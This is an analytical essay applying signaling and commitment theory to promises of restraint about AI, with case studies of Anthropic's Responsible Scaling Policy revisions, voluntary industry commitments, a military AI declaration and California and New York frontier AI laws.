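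Takei and colleagues tested whether people in a threatened country expect a foreign leader to lose approval at home after an empty threat. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a scenario in which a fictional Country A objects to an American military base in a neighboring country. Half of the participants read that Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. The other half read that the leader made no threat and did nothing. The share of participants who thought that Country A's people would approve of their leader was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

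People who receive a signal can therefore recognize audience costs when a researcher asks about them, but Khrushchev would have had to think of them unprompted. Takei and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Yarhi-Milo that found experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs than on an adversary's signals.

The threat also made participants 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to expect an attack. This doesn't show that audience costs made the threat credible, because the comparison was with no threat at all, and around half of the people in Quek's games gave way to threats that cost nothing.

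Audiences may punish a leader who threatens and then backs down for breaking a promise, for making a belligerent threat in the first place, or for seeming incompetent. Takei and colleagues deliberately did not separate these reasons, because they wanted to know only whether outsiders expected a penalty. But the reason determines which form of cost is involved. A penalty for breaking a promise ties the leader's hands, whereas a penalty for belligerence is closer to a sunk cost, because leaders incur it as soon as they make the threat, whether or not war follows.

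Competence is harder to classify, since a leader can look foolish either by carrying out a bad threat or by dropping it. It may also matter most. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes research by Nomikos and Sambanis, who found that citizens care more about whether their leader seems competent than about how well the leader manages the nation's reputation. If that is right, a leader who can present a reversal as good judgment may escape much of the penalty.

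Fearon and others expected democracies to have an advantage here, because their voters can remove a leader. The experiments give this little support. In Takei and colleagues' study, an empty threat cut expected approval by 27 points when Country A was a democracy and by 30 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kertzer and colleagues found that both the American public and elite decision makers saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies. On this evidence, an audience abroad would not automatically find a public commitment from Washington more credible than one from Beijing.

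### Threats and conciliatory gestures

These experiments all tested threats or resolve, and none asked participants to judge a promise of restraint, let alone a commitment about AI. There is some evidence that people are harder to convince of peaceful intentions than of hostile ones.

*Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment that compared how a representative sample of Americans reacted to another country's aggressive and conciliatory moves. Participants took the mobilization of even a small part of the country's army as credible evidence of hostility, but they did not take the withdrawal of a large part as credible evidence of goodwill. The size of the gesture had mattered a great deal in Quek's survey, but here it did little to help a country that wanted to look peaceful. If governments read AI programs in the same way, one new computing cluster in a rival country would alarm them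 more than the closure of several old ones would reassure them.

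## Why a promise of restraint is harder to believe than a threat

The Americans in that last experiment believed in hostility more readily than in goodwill, and they had some reason to. Most AI commitments are assurances. An insincere sender has strong motives for giving one, and a sincere sender often has to give something up to do so.

Yoder's *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) distinguishes threats from assurances by how a dishonest sender would lie. A state making a threat wants to look more hostile than it is, because its opponent will then concede more, while a state giving an assurance wants to look friendlier than it is, because its rival may otherwise take precautions. The sender has a motive to reassure only if the receiver is unsure of the sender's goals and can protect itself in a way that hurts the sender, such as an embargo, an arms buildup or, when the sender is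 a company, a strict law.

### What reassurance costs a sincere sender

Tying hands costs a resolved leader nothing in Fearon's model, but Yoder finds few free signals of this kind for reassurance. The signals that scholars most often recommend cost peaceful states something too:

- Cutting an army, or passing up an easy conquest, leaves a peaceful state weaker against third parties.
- An arms control treaty is informative only if it favors the receiver, since a hostile state would happily sign one that favored itself.
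- Buying only defensive weapons is expensive when offensive ones are more efficient. When defensive weapons are more efficient, some hostile states will buy them too.
- Supporting international institutions costs money, and a peaceful state may prefer to let a stronger one pay. In the late 19th century Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States disliked free trade or was just free-riding.

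A developer that pauses to signal restraint loses ground to every competitor, including reckless ones. If strong signals would hurt sincere senders too much, they send weak ones, which insincere senders can copy. Threats are easier to signal because an army that demonstrates resolve is also useful to a state that means to fight, which offsets part of the sacrifice.

Public pledges may be an exception, because a sincere sender faces no penalty for a promise it keeps. But Yoder points out that hawkish voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. The evidence is mixed, however. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

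Receivers also struggle to identify the motive behind a sender's behavior. China might want the South China Sea for its resources, for national pride, to control shipping, or to shift the military balance. The United States would mind the shipping and military motives far more, so China has reason to stress resources and pride whatever its real motive. By contrast, in a dispute over known demands, a state does better to be honest about what it wants most. AI makes motives even harder to identify because a government can describe almost any large computing cluster as a project for medicine or economic growth.

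### Kydd's model of building trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how peaceful states could still find one another. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restate his model and test it. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. In the second meeting a state's payoffs are:

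| What happens | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

The first meeting has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which sets the early stakes. Hostile and benign states lose equally if the other side takes advantage of them. But a hostile state that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit its partner, which a benign state doesn't want to do.

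Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and expects benign states to cooperate at first and hostile ones to defect. A hostile state that defects at once earns 2α from a benign partner and nothing from a hostile one, for an average of 2α/3. If it cooperates first and defects later, it earns α + 2 from a benign partner but loses α to a hostile one, for an average of (2 − α)/3. It therefore defects at once, revealing that it is hostile, if α is above 2/3. A benign state averages 2/3 by cooperating and α/3 by defecting, so it cooperates if α is below 2. When α is between 2/3 and 2, only benign states cooperate in the first meeting, and they can trust each other in the second.

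Kydd proved that some such range exists however little the states trust each other at first, but with these payoffs it shrinks fast as trust falls. If each state sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other is benign, α has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25, and real governments could hardly set the stakes of a first agreement that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all students, play the game for money. Early cooperation became more informative as the stakes rose. Benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model implies, but still did much worse than it predicts. When trust started at one in three, these pairs failed to cooperate in the second meeting 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The results support Kydd's mechanism, but low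 initial trust hurt cooperation more than his model predicts for rational players.

### Rising powers have reason to wait

Kydd's method only works if an early prize is large enough to tempt a hostile state into revealing itself. This is difficult when the later prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Anything the state could gain early would be tiny by comparison (in Kydd's terms, α is close to zero), so a hostile state cooperates until it has the lead.

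Yoder describes this as a general problem with rising powers. By the early 2000s, China had done little to upset the existing order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have behaved well while cooperation was helping it grow. Rising power makes threats more believable, because a state that is willing to fight while weak will be more willing once it is strong. Yoder shows in *Hedging for Better Bets* that a declining state can reduce what a hostile state gains by feigning friendship if it adopts limited containment short of war. The hostile state then meets some opposition even when it pretends to be friendly, but a state that really is friendly meets that opposition too.

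A shift in power can also cause war between two states that know everything about each other (Powell 2006, *War as a Commitment Problem*). The rising state would like to avoid war by promising its rival generous terms in the future. But once it is stronger, it can take more by force or the threat of force, so it can't credibly promise to remain generous. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

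Suppose war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning will soon increase by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the declining state attacks when the increase is more than 25 percentage points. If the rising state's chance will go from 50% to near certainty, the declining state attacks unless war would destroy at least a third of the value, as a nuclear war surely would. In Powell's model, the rising state needs a way to limit what it will later want to do, because better information about its intentions would only confirm the danger.

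### Patell and Guest's model

Patell and Guest combine the two difficulties. Their sender is a state on course for a decisive strategic advantage through AI, and the receiver is a rival that could start a war to prevent it. The game reverses Fearon's, with the sender trying to prove restraint where his defender tried to prove resolve:

1. The sender learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, which the rival can't see, and chooses a signal of size *m*.
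2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war, which costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If there is no war, the sender gains the decisive advantage and either exploits it or holds back.

An aggressive sender gains *V* by exploiting its advantage, and a restrained one gains nothing. The rival loses *V<sub>B</sub>*, which is more than war would cost it. If the sender holds back, the rival gets 0. The four forms of cost differ only in when the sender loses *m*. For an aggressive sender the payoffs are:

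| Form of cost | Rival attacks | Sender exploits its lead | Sender holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −*c* | *V* − *m* | 0 |
| Sinking costs | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment costs | −*c* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Reducible costs | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | 0 |

If *V* is 100, *c* is 30 and *V<sub>B</sub>* is 200, a rival that was sure it faced an aggressive sender would attack, because losing 30 is better than losing 200.

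**Tying hands** works if the penalty is at least 100. An aggressive sender then gains nothing by exploiting its lead, so it holds back, and the rival has no reason to attack even though it never learns which type of sender it faces. Both types accept the penalty because staying silent would lead to a war in which they would lose 30.

Getting the two types to reveal themselves is harder. An aggressive sender would have to prefer war to signaling, but it can always signal, hold back and finish with 0. Patell and Guest therefore assume that it dislikes holding back, because an unused lead may let the rival catch up. If this fear lowers its payoff from holding back by at least 30, holding back is no better for it than war, which it values at −30. If the penalty for exploiting the lead after signaling is also at least 130, exploiting the lead is no better either, because 100 − 130 is −30. Only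 the restrained type then signals.

This separation is worse than both types holding back, because the rival attacks every sender that stays silent. A milder fear of leaving a lead unused also raises the penalty needed for peace. If holding back lowers the aggressive sender's payoff by 20, the penalty has to be 120 before both types will hold back.

**Reducible costs** have the same thresholds. A deposit of 100, held in escrow by a third party for instance, restrains both types if the sender forfeits it by exploiting its lead. But if the signal fails and the rival attacks anyway, a restrained state that has tied its hands loses 30, while one that has paid a deposit of 100 loses 130, because in the model it doesn't recover the deposit after a war.

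**Sinking costs** can't restrain an aggressive sender, because the sender has lost the money whether or not it exploits its lead. Sinking costs can't reveal the sender's type either. A restrained sender will pay up to 30 to avoid a war. An aggressive one will pay up to 130, because it avoids the same war and can also exploit its lead. Any amount large enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore deter the restrained type too.

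**Installment costs** fail for the same reason. The sender doesn't bear them if war comes first. Otherwise both types of sender bear the same costs, and the aggressive type has more to gain by agreeing to them.

In the earlier example of a territorial threat, a resolved defender had more to gain from being believed than an unresolved one, so a sunk cost could distinguish the two. With an assurance, the sender that intends to abuse the receiver's trust gains the most from it.

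### If the signal costs the aggressive type more

The result for sunk costs assumes, as Spence's model does not, that a signal of a given size weighs equally on both types. Suppose instead that it weighs *k* times as heavily on the aggressive type. The restrained type will still send a signal of no more than 30, while the aggressive type gives up once *k* × *m* reaches 130. A signal of 30 therefore separates them if *k* is at least 130/30, or about 4.3. In general, *k* must be at least 1 + *V*/*c*, so the required ratio rises with the value of exploiting the lead. If that value were 1,000, *k* would have to be more than 34.

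Giving up a weapon might make a promise of restraint believable, but a donation is unlikely to. Kydd argued that a hostile state gives up more by showing restraint, because only a hostile state wanted to attack. Suppose a government disbands a cyber unit that is worth 25 for defense and another 110 for attack if the government is aggressive. A restrained government loses 25 and an aggressive one loses 135, so only a restrained government would disband the unit.

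Disbanding the unit could fail as a signal in two cases. If powerful AI will soon let the government rebuild the unit in a week, the aggressive type gives up very little by disbanding it. And if the government can't exploit its lead without the unit, disbanding it also removes the option of breaking the promise. A rival would welcome that, but the restraint would no longer depend on the government's type.

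### Power shift and type shift

In the calculations above, the penalty hurts as much when the sender is tempted to break its promise as it did when the sender made it. Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt that penalties are this stable.

The power shift problem is that a cost which looks large today may look trivial to a state that has gained a decisive advantage. If AI raised a country's income tenfold, forfeiting a fixed sum for breaking a promise might do only 10 units of harm instead of 100, while the gain from domination stayed at 100 or grew. Other states' disapproval would also matter less once the country no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some cost to reputation would remain, since a country might rather be admired than feared, but probably not enough to make a promise credible.

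A government's past good behavior becomes less informative for a similar reason. It shows how the government acts when others can resist it, but the rival wants to know how it will act when they can't.

The type shift problem is that the sender may change. Voters may choose a more aggressive government, or the same leaders may grow more ambitious as domination becomes achievable. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained sender turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. A rival that trusts the sender completely today still expects to lose *p* × *V<sub>B</sub>* by waiting, so it holds off only if *p* is at most *c*/*V<sub>B</sub>*. With a loss *V<sub>B</sub>* of 200 and a war cost *c* of 30, the limit is 0.15. If each change of government had an 8% chance of producing an aggressive one, two changes would push *p* above that limit.

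Patell and Guest present this limit as a way the tied-hands result can fail, but it applies only if the penalty is smaller than what the changed sender would gain. A penalty of 100 restrains any government that values domination at 100 or less, including one that was peaceful when it made the promise. The limit matters if the next government would gain 150, or if growing wealth has weakened the penalty. It also matters whenever the rival relied on what a signal revealed about the sender's character.

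### When the lead is uncertain or temporary

In the model, the sender is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest regard this as the hardest case and think real rivals will be much less sure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the sender will get it, or that the sender would abuse it.

A promise of restraint can prevent war more easily when the rival doubts that the sender will gain the advantage or that it would exploit it. Suppose the rival attacks if the overall risk of exploitation exceeds 15%. If it sees a 50% chance that the sender will gain the advantage and a 40% chance that the sender would then exploit it, the overall risk is 20%, so the rival attacks. A promise that lowers the second figure to 25% brings the overall risk down to 12.5% and prevents the war. If the sender were certain to gain the advantage, the promise would have to lower that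 figure to 15%.

There are good reasons for doubt when the rival has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to allow a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defense. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, using a system it could never test under real conditions. The defender could add decoys or smuggle weapons into the attacker's territory. Even a country with a vastly larger economy could not invade safely.

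If the sender's lead is temporary and the rival expects to catch up, the sender also has less to gain and the rival less to lose. With a gain of 20, a penalty of 20 is enough to restrain both types. The penalty is more durable because the rival might retaliate once the lead ends, and the promise has to hold only until then. Sunk costs still fail to separate the types, because the aggressive sender would accept a cost of up to 50 and the restrained one only up to 30.

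Uncertainty can also do harm. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to a breakthrough makes miscalculation more likely. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so a rival might attack to prevent an advantage that was never possible. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of its AI.

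A promise of restraint can have this effect by accident, because a state that vows not to abuse a decisive advantage implies that it may soon have one. In the example, suppose the promise lowers the chance of abuse to 25% but raises the rival's estimate of the lead from 50% to 70%. The rival then faces an overall risk of 17.5% and attacks after all. Patell and Guest note a similar danger in new rules for AI-derived weapons, which could lead states to think such weapons are on the way, though they expect the benefits to outweigh this danger.

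Mueller also observes that a state can reassure rivals by remaining open to punishment, but that this conflicts with protecting itself. A state that hardens its data centers against attack makes a preventive strike less likely to succeed, but it also removes one of the few ways its rivals could punish it for breaking its word.

### When the sender is a company

A developer that promises restraint to its own government is in a weaker position than the state in the model. Courts can fine it, customers can leave and investors can sell. These penalties will probably still exist when the developer decides whether to keep its promise, so the power shift problem is milder. The government can also wait, because it can usually pass a law after a breach, whereas a rival state fears that it will soon be too late to act.

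In the earlier example of the two developers, a donation doesn't show the government which one is sincere, but a large enough penalty keeps both to their word. The basic problem with assurances therefore applies to companies too, though the penalties needed are closer to what courts and markets can impose.

Markets may also make a promise of restraint easier to believe. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which leaders can reveal their intentions just by announcing that they will cooperate, if businesses then make expensive changes in response. Insincere leaders don't make the announcement because they are unwilling to mislead businesses into wasting that money. A developer that announced a year's delay might likewise lead its suppliers and customers to change their own plans, and would have to answer to them if it released its AI model early. The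 effect is weaker when markets are imperfect, as in much of the AI industry, where a handful of suppliers and developers dominate.

Investors and customers may also reward a company for breaking its promise. If a company's shares rise when it drops a safety promise, its investors resemble the hawkish voters who don't mind their leader deceiving a rival. If a company grew powerful enough to ignore courts and regulators, the power shift problem would return in full.

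Foreign governments may not distinguish between a company and its home state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. The American government also buys AI from private developers for military use, so a company could keep all its promises while selling models to a state that has made none.

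## Tying hands by public pledge

The simplest way for a developer to tie its hands is to publish a promise. Most voluntary commitments by AI companies, and some by governments, take this form.

### What makes a pledge binding

A public pledge binds its sender if the promise is clear, outsiders can see a breach, some audience cares about it, and the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the promise. If one of these conditions is weak, another has to be stronger to compensate. In the earlier example, credibility was worth 10 to the insincere developer and ignoring a danger was worth 20, so any penalty above 10 deterred it from making a false promise. If outsiders would notice only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 20. If the developer could also escape the penalty for half of the noticed breaches by disputing the wording, the penalty has to exceed 40.

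An AI developer has several audiences that could impose such a penalty:

| Audience | What it can do | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Switch to another supplier | They may care more about price and quality |
| Staff | Resign, turn down job offers, expose a breach | They may own shares in the company |
| Investors | Sell, or refuse new money | They may profit from the breach |
| Legislators | Replace the promise with a law | They may fear slowing domestic companies |
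| Rivals | Drop similar promises, hire unhappy staff | They may welcome an excuse to relax |

Staff are in the best position to notice a breach. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets employees report suspected violations anonymously. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

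Recruits have some influence too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new hires who came because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an incentive to tell this story, and it is about rewarding good practice. Punishing a broken promise is harder for employees, since those who joined because of the promise would have to give up their jobs.

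### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known pledge by an AI developer is in the first version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its own models at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show a limited ability to operate autonomously. Each higher level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release if it became able to build more capable models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

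This promise was unusually specific. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have made the main promise easier to keep.

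The policy gave Anthropic several ways to loosen its commitments. Anthropic could conclude that a test had been too cautious and write a new one. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic could also relax the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state risking catastrophe by rushing AI development. By 2025 the policy also allowed weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead without the required ones.

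In a public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses it found in its own compliance with the policy during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval to six months. Admitting minor lapses is to its credit, but outsiders had no independent way to check whether there were serious ones.

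In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed a security standard shortly before it had to meet it. That month it activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time, and it amended a footnote so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it in the log. The old standard may have been unrealistic, but a promise to meet a standard is weak if the sender can lower the standard just before having to meet it.

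### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | First version, 2023 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
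| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause; some promises that depend on competitors |
| Future safety work | Required safeguards for each level | Published goals that Anthropic grades itself on but may change |
| Public reporting | Test results, where possible | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, in consultation with the Trust |

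In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety and now prioritized competitiveness. And a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

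These reasons stemmed from a worry about competition. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that also cited "heightened competition".

### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky worked on the original idea for responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. He later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a binding promise helps only if its author can predict which action will be right. If the author guesses wrong, the promise diverts effort into measures that do little for safety, or encourages people to follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

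Karnofsky also argues that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause that would have badly hurt the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models were below the threshold or that its safeguards were on track.

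In Fearon's model, everyone can see whether a leader has backed down. But when an AI developer pledges to pause under a certain condition, the developer itself decides whether that condition has arisen. This is a serious problem for such pledges, because the penalty for backing down falls on a developer that assesses its models honestly. An insincere one can avoid visibly breaking its word by repeatedly finding that its models are just short of the threshold.

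Karnofsky also doubts that a unilateral pause would do much good. He expects that some competitors would see it as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous. He accepts that pausing unilaterally could be right in some future situation, but he doesn't think anyone can reliably specify that situation in advance. He also doesn't believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a prior commitment to do so. He thinks it is better to admit this early than to abandon the promise when it starts to matter.

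### The critics and the penalty

The critics mainly complain that other people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects statements by Anthropic staff that presented it as firm. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argues that these assurances made working there more socially acceptable.

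Karnofsky defends Anthropic by pointing out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But he also concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. The critics have the stronger argument, because a company that lets its staff present a promise as firm gains the credibility of a firm promise, even if the text allows revisions.

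Mowshowitz and Habryka, who watched the pledge most closely, do not think Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would, but both think it should be held accountable for breaking its promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change in advance.

The visible consequences for Anthropic were a loss of trust and some bad press. Mowshowitz reports that nearly all mainstream coverage described the company as walking back its core safety promises. Some of the harshest critics had little trust in it to begin with. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never trusted the policy, so for him it had been cheap talk from the start.

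There is little sign that the penalty slowed the company. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (November 2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Breaking the promise may still have hurt the company, which might otherwise have hired or sold even more. But any penalty was evidently too small to make Anthropic restore the promise.

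Anthropic has held models back without being bound to do so. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had delayed its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models the following month. Such delays may be evidence of the company's type, because it gives up revenue. They don't show that its hands are tied, because it can end them whenever it likes.

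### Whether a revisable pledge ties hands at all

A sender that can revise its promise can do so instead of breaking it, so the pledge is only as strong as the penalty for revising it. Suppose that the penalty for a breach in the earlier example is 12, but the penalty for an open revision is only 4, in bad publicity. The insincere developer can promise, gain 10 for credibility, revise the promise when it becomes inconvenient and then gain 20 by ignoring the danger. It ends up with 26, compared with 20 for promising nothing.

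Revising the pledge does carry some cost. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and needed a year to get it, and he rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its promises at any time. The company must also publish each new version by the date it takes effect and keep a record of the differences. But the chief executive and another company officer propose changes, the board approves them, and no outsider can veto them.

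Smaller changes to a pledge are easier to make. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. Some gave outsiders more power, including one that allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Others redefined the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. These changes may well have been improvements, and Anthropic published them. Still, redefining a threshold can change what a promise requires while attracting less attention than dropping the promise would.

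The case for revisable pledges is strongest when nobody knows what the right safeguards will be. A developer that fixed its 2023 rules forever might now be spending its security budget on the wrong threats.

A revisable pledge can also change behavior. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. That work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to put it off. When employees later considered relaxing the protections, they would point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next public report. The new goals may work similarly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one of them, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early.

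Embarrassment can evidently make a company do useful work it might otherwise neglect. A pause is a much harder test because a company would gain far more by breaking that promise. If Karnofsky is right that no leading company would pause on its own, Anthropic's pledge tied its hands on the cheaper safeguards but was close to cheap talk on the pause.

A company could make its pledge harder to escape and still leave room to correct mistakes, for instance by promising six months' public notice before any weakening takes effect. Customers and legislators would then have time to respond before the company benefited from the change. The company could shorten the notice period too, but that would be an obvious warning.

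### The White House and Seoul commitments

Anthropic's policy also helped fulfill promises to governments. The 2025 version states that the policy helps satisfy two sets of voluntary commitments, which many of Anthropic's competitors also made.

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

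A zero means a company disclosed nothing that earned credit, so it might still have had good security. But an audience that can't tell a secretive company from a negligent one can't punish the negligent one. The companies had promised to protect their weights, but not to show anyone that they had done so.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. This second promise resembles Anthropic's promise to pause, but each company sets its own thresholds, so it can comply by choosing lenient ones. Anthropic's 2026 revision fits poorly with the spirit of the Seoul promise, but the promise is worded so loosely that a breach is hard to prove.

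Publishing a framework by a fixed date is easy to check, and several companies missed the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and published a full version in August 2025. By the end of that year, twelve companies had published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none clearly stated which capabilities would lead the company to pause development. The grades covered only what companies had written, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

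When an audience did object to a specific breach, the penalty was mild. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them. Legislators can also bind companies by law, and California and New York now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks.

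### A pledge between states

Governments make public pledges about AI too. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. States that endorse it pledge, among other things, to test military AI systems rigorously, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text omitted this.

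By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, though not China or Russia. It is not legally binding, and no inspectors check whether states comply. Much of the wording leaves each government to decide which steps are appropriate. Armed forces also keep their tests and failures secret, so other countries might learn of a breach only after an accident, if at all.

Congress, American voters and the allies that fight alongside the United States are best able to punish it for breaking a pledge. Allies could refuse to share data or to operate with systems they considered unsafe, but they also depend on American protection. Yoder points out that hawkish voters may not object to a breach. China and Russia could not respond by withdrawing a matching promise, because they have made none.

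American support for such statements has since weakened. Reuters reported in February 2026 that about a third of the countries at a summit in Spain had backed a new declaration on military AI, but that the United States and China had declined to sign it. This doesn't breach the old text, but it gives other governments less reason to expect that the United States would feel bound by that text.

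## Tying hands by law, company structure and treaty

A company that makes a voluntary pledge writes the promise, judges its own compliance and decides when to change the terms. A law, a charter or a treaty can give some of these powers to someone else, such as a regulator, a trustee or another government. How far such an arrangement ties the sender's hands depends on which powers the sender gives up.

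### State laws that enforce a developer's own rules

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and what safeguards it then applies. It is now illegal for a company to violate its own framework.

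But the law doesn't specify how strict those rules must be, and the company can rewrite them. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. A developer could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law, and the public might not find out for a month.

SB 53 does more to make developers honest. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or their compliance, and from retaliating against safety staff who report violations to the state's attorney general. Anthropic's old pledge left the company to judge its own models. The law partly addresses this weakness, because an employee who sees managers hide a test result can now report it with legal protection. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that reads ambiguous results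 optimistically has a defense.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these rules, including a developer's duty to comply with its framework and its freedom to rewrite it. It is stricter about reporting. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new state office. In both states, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework.

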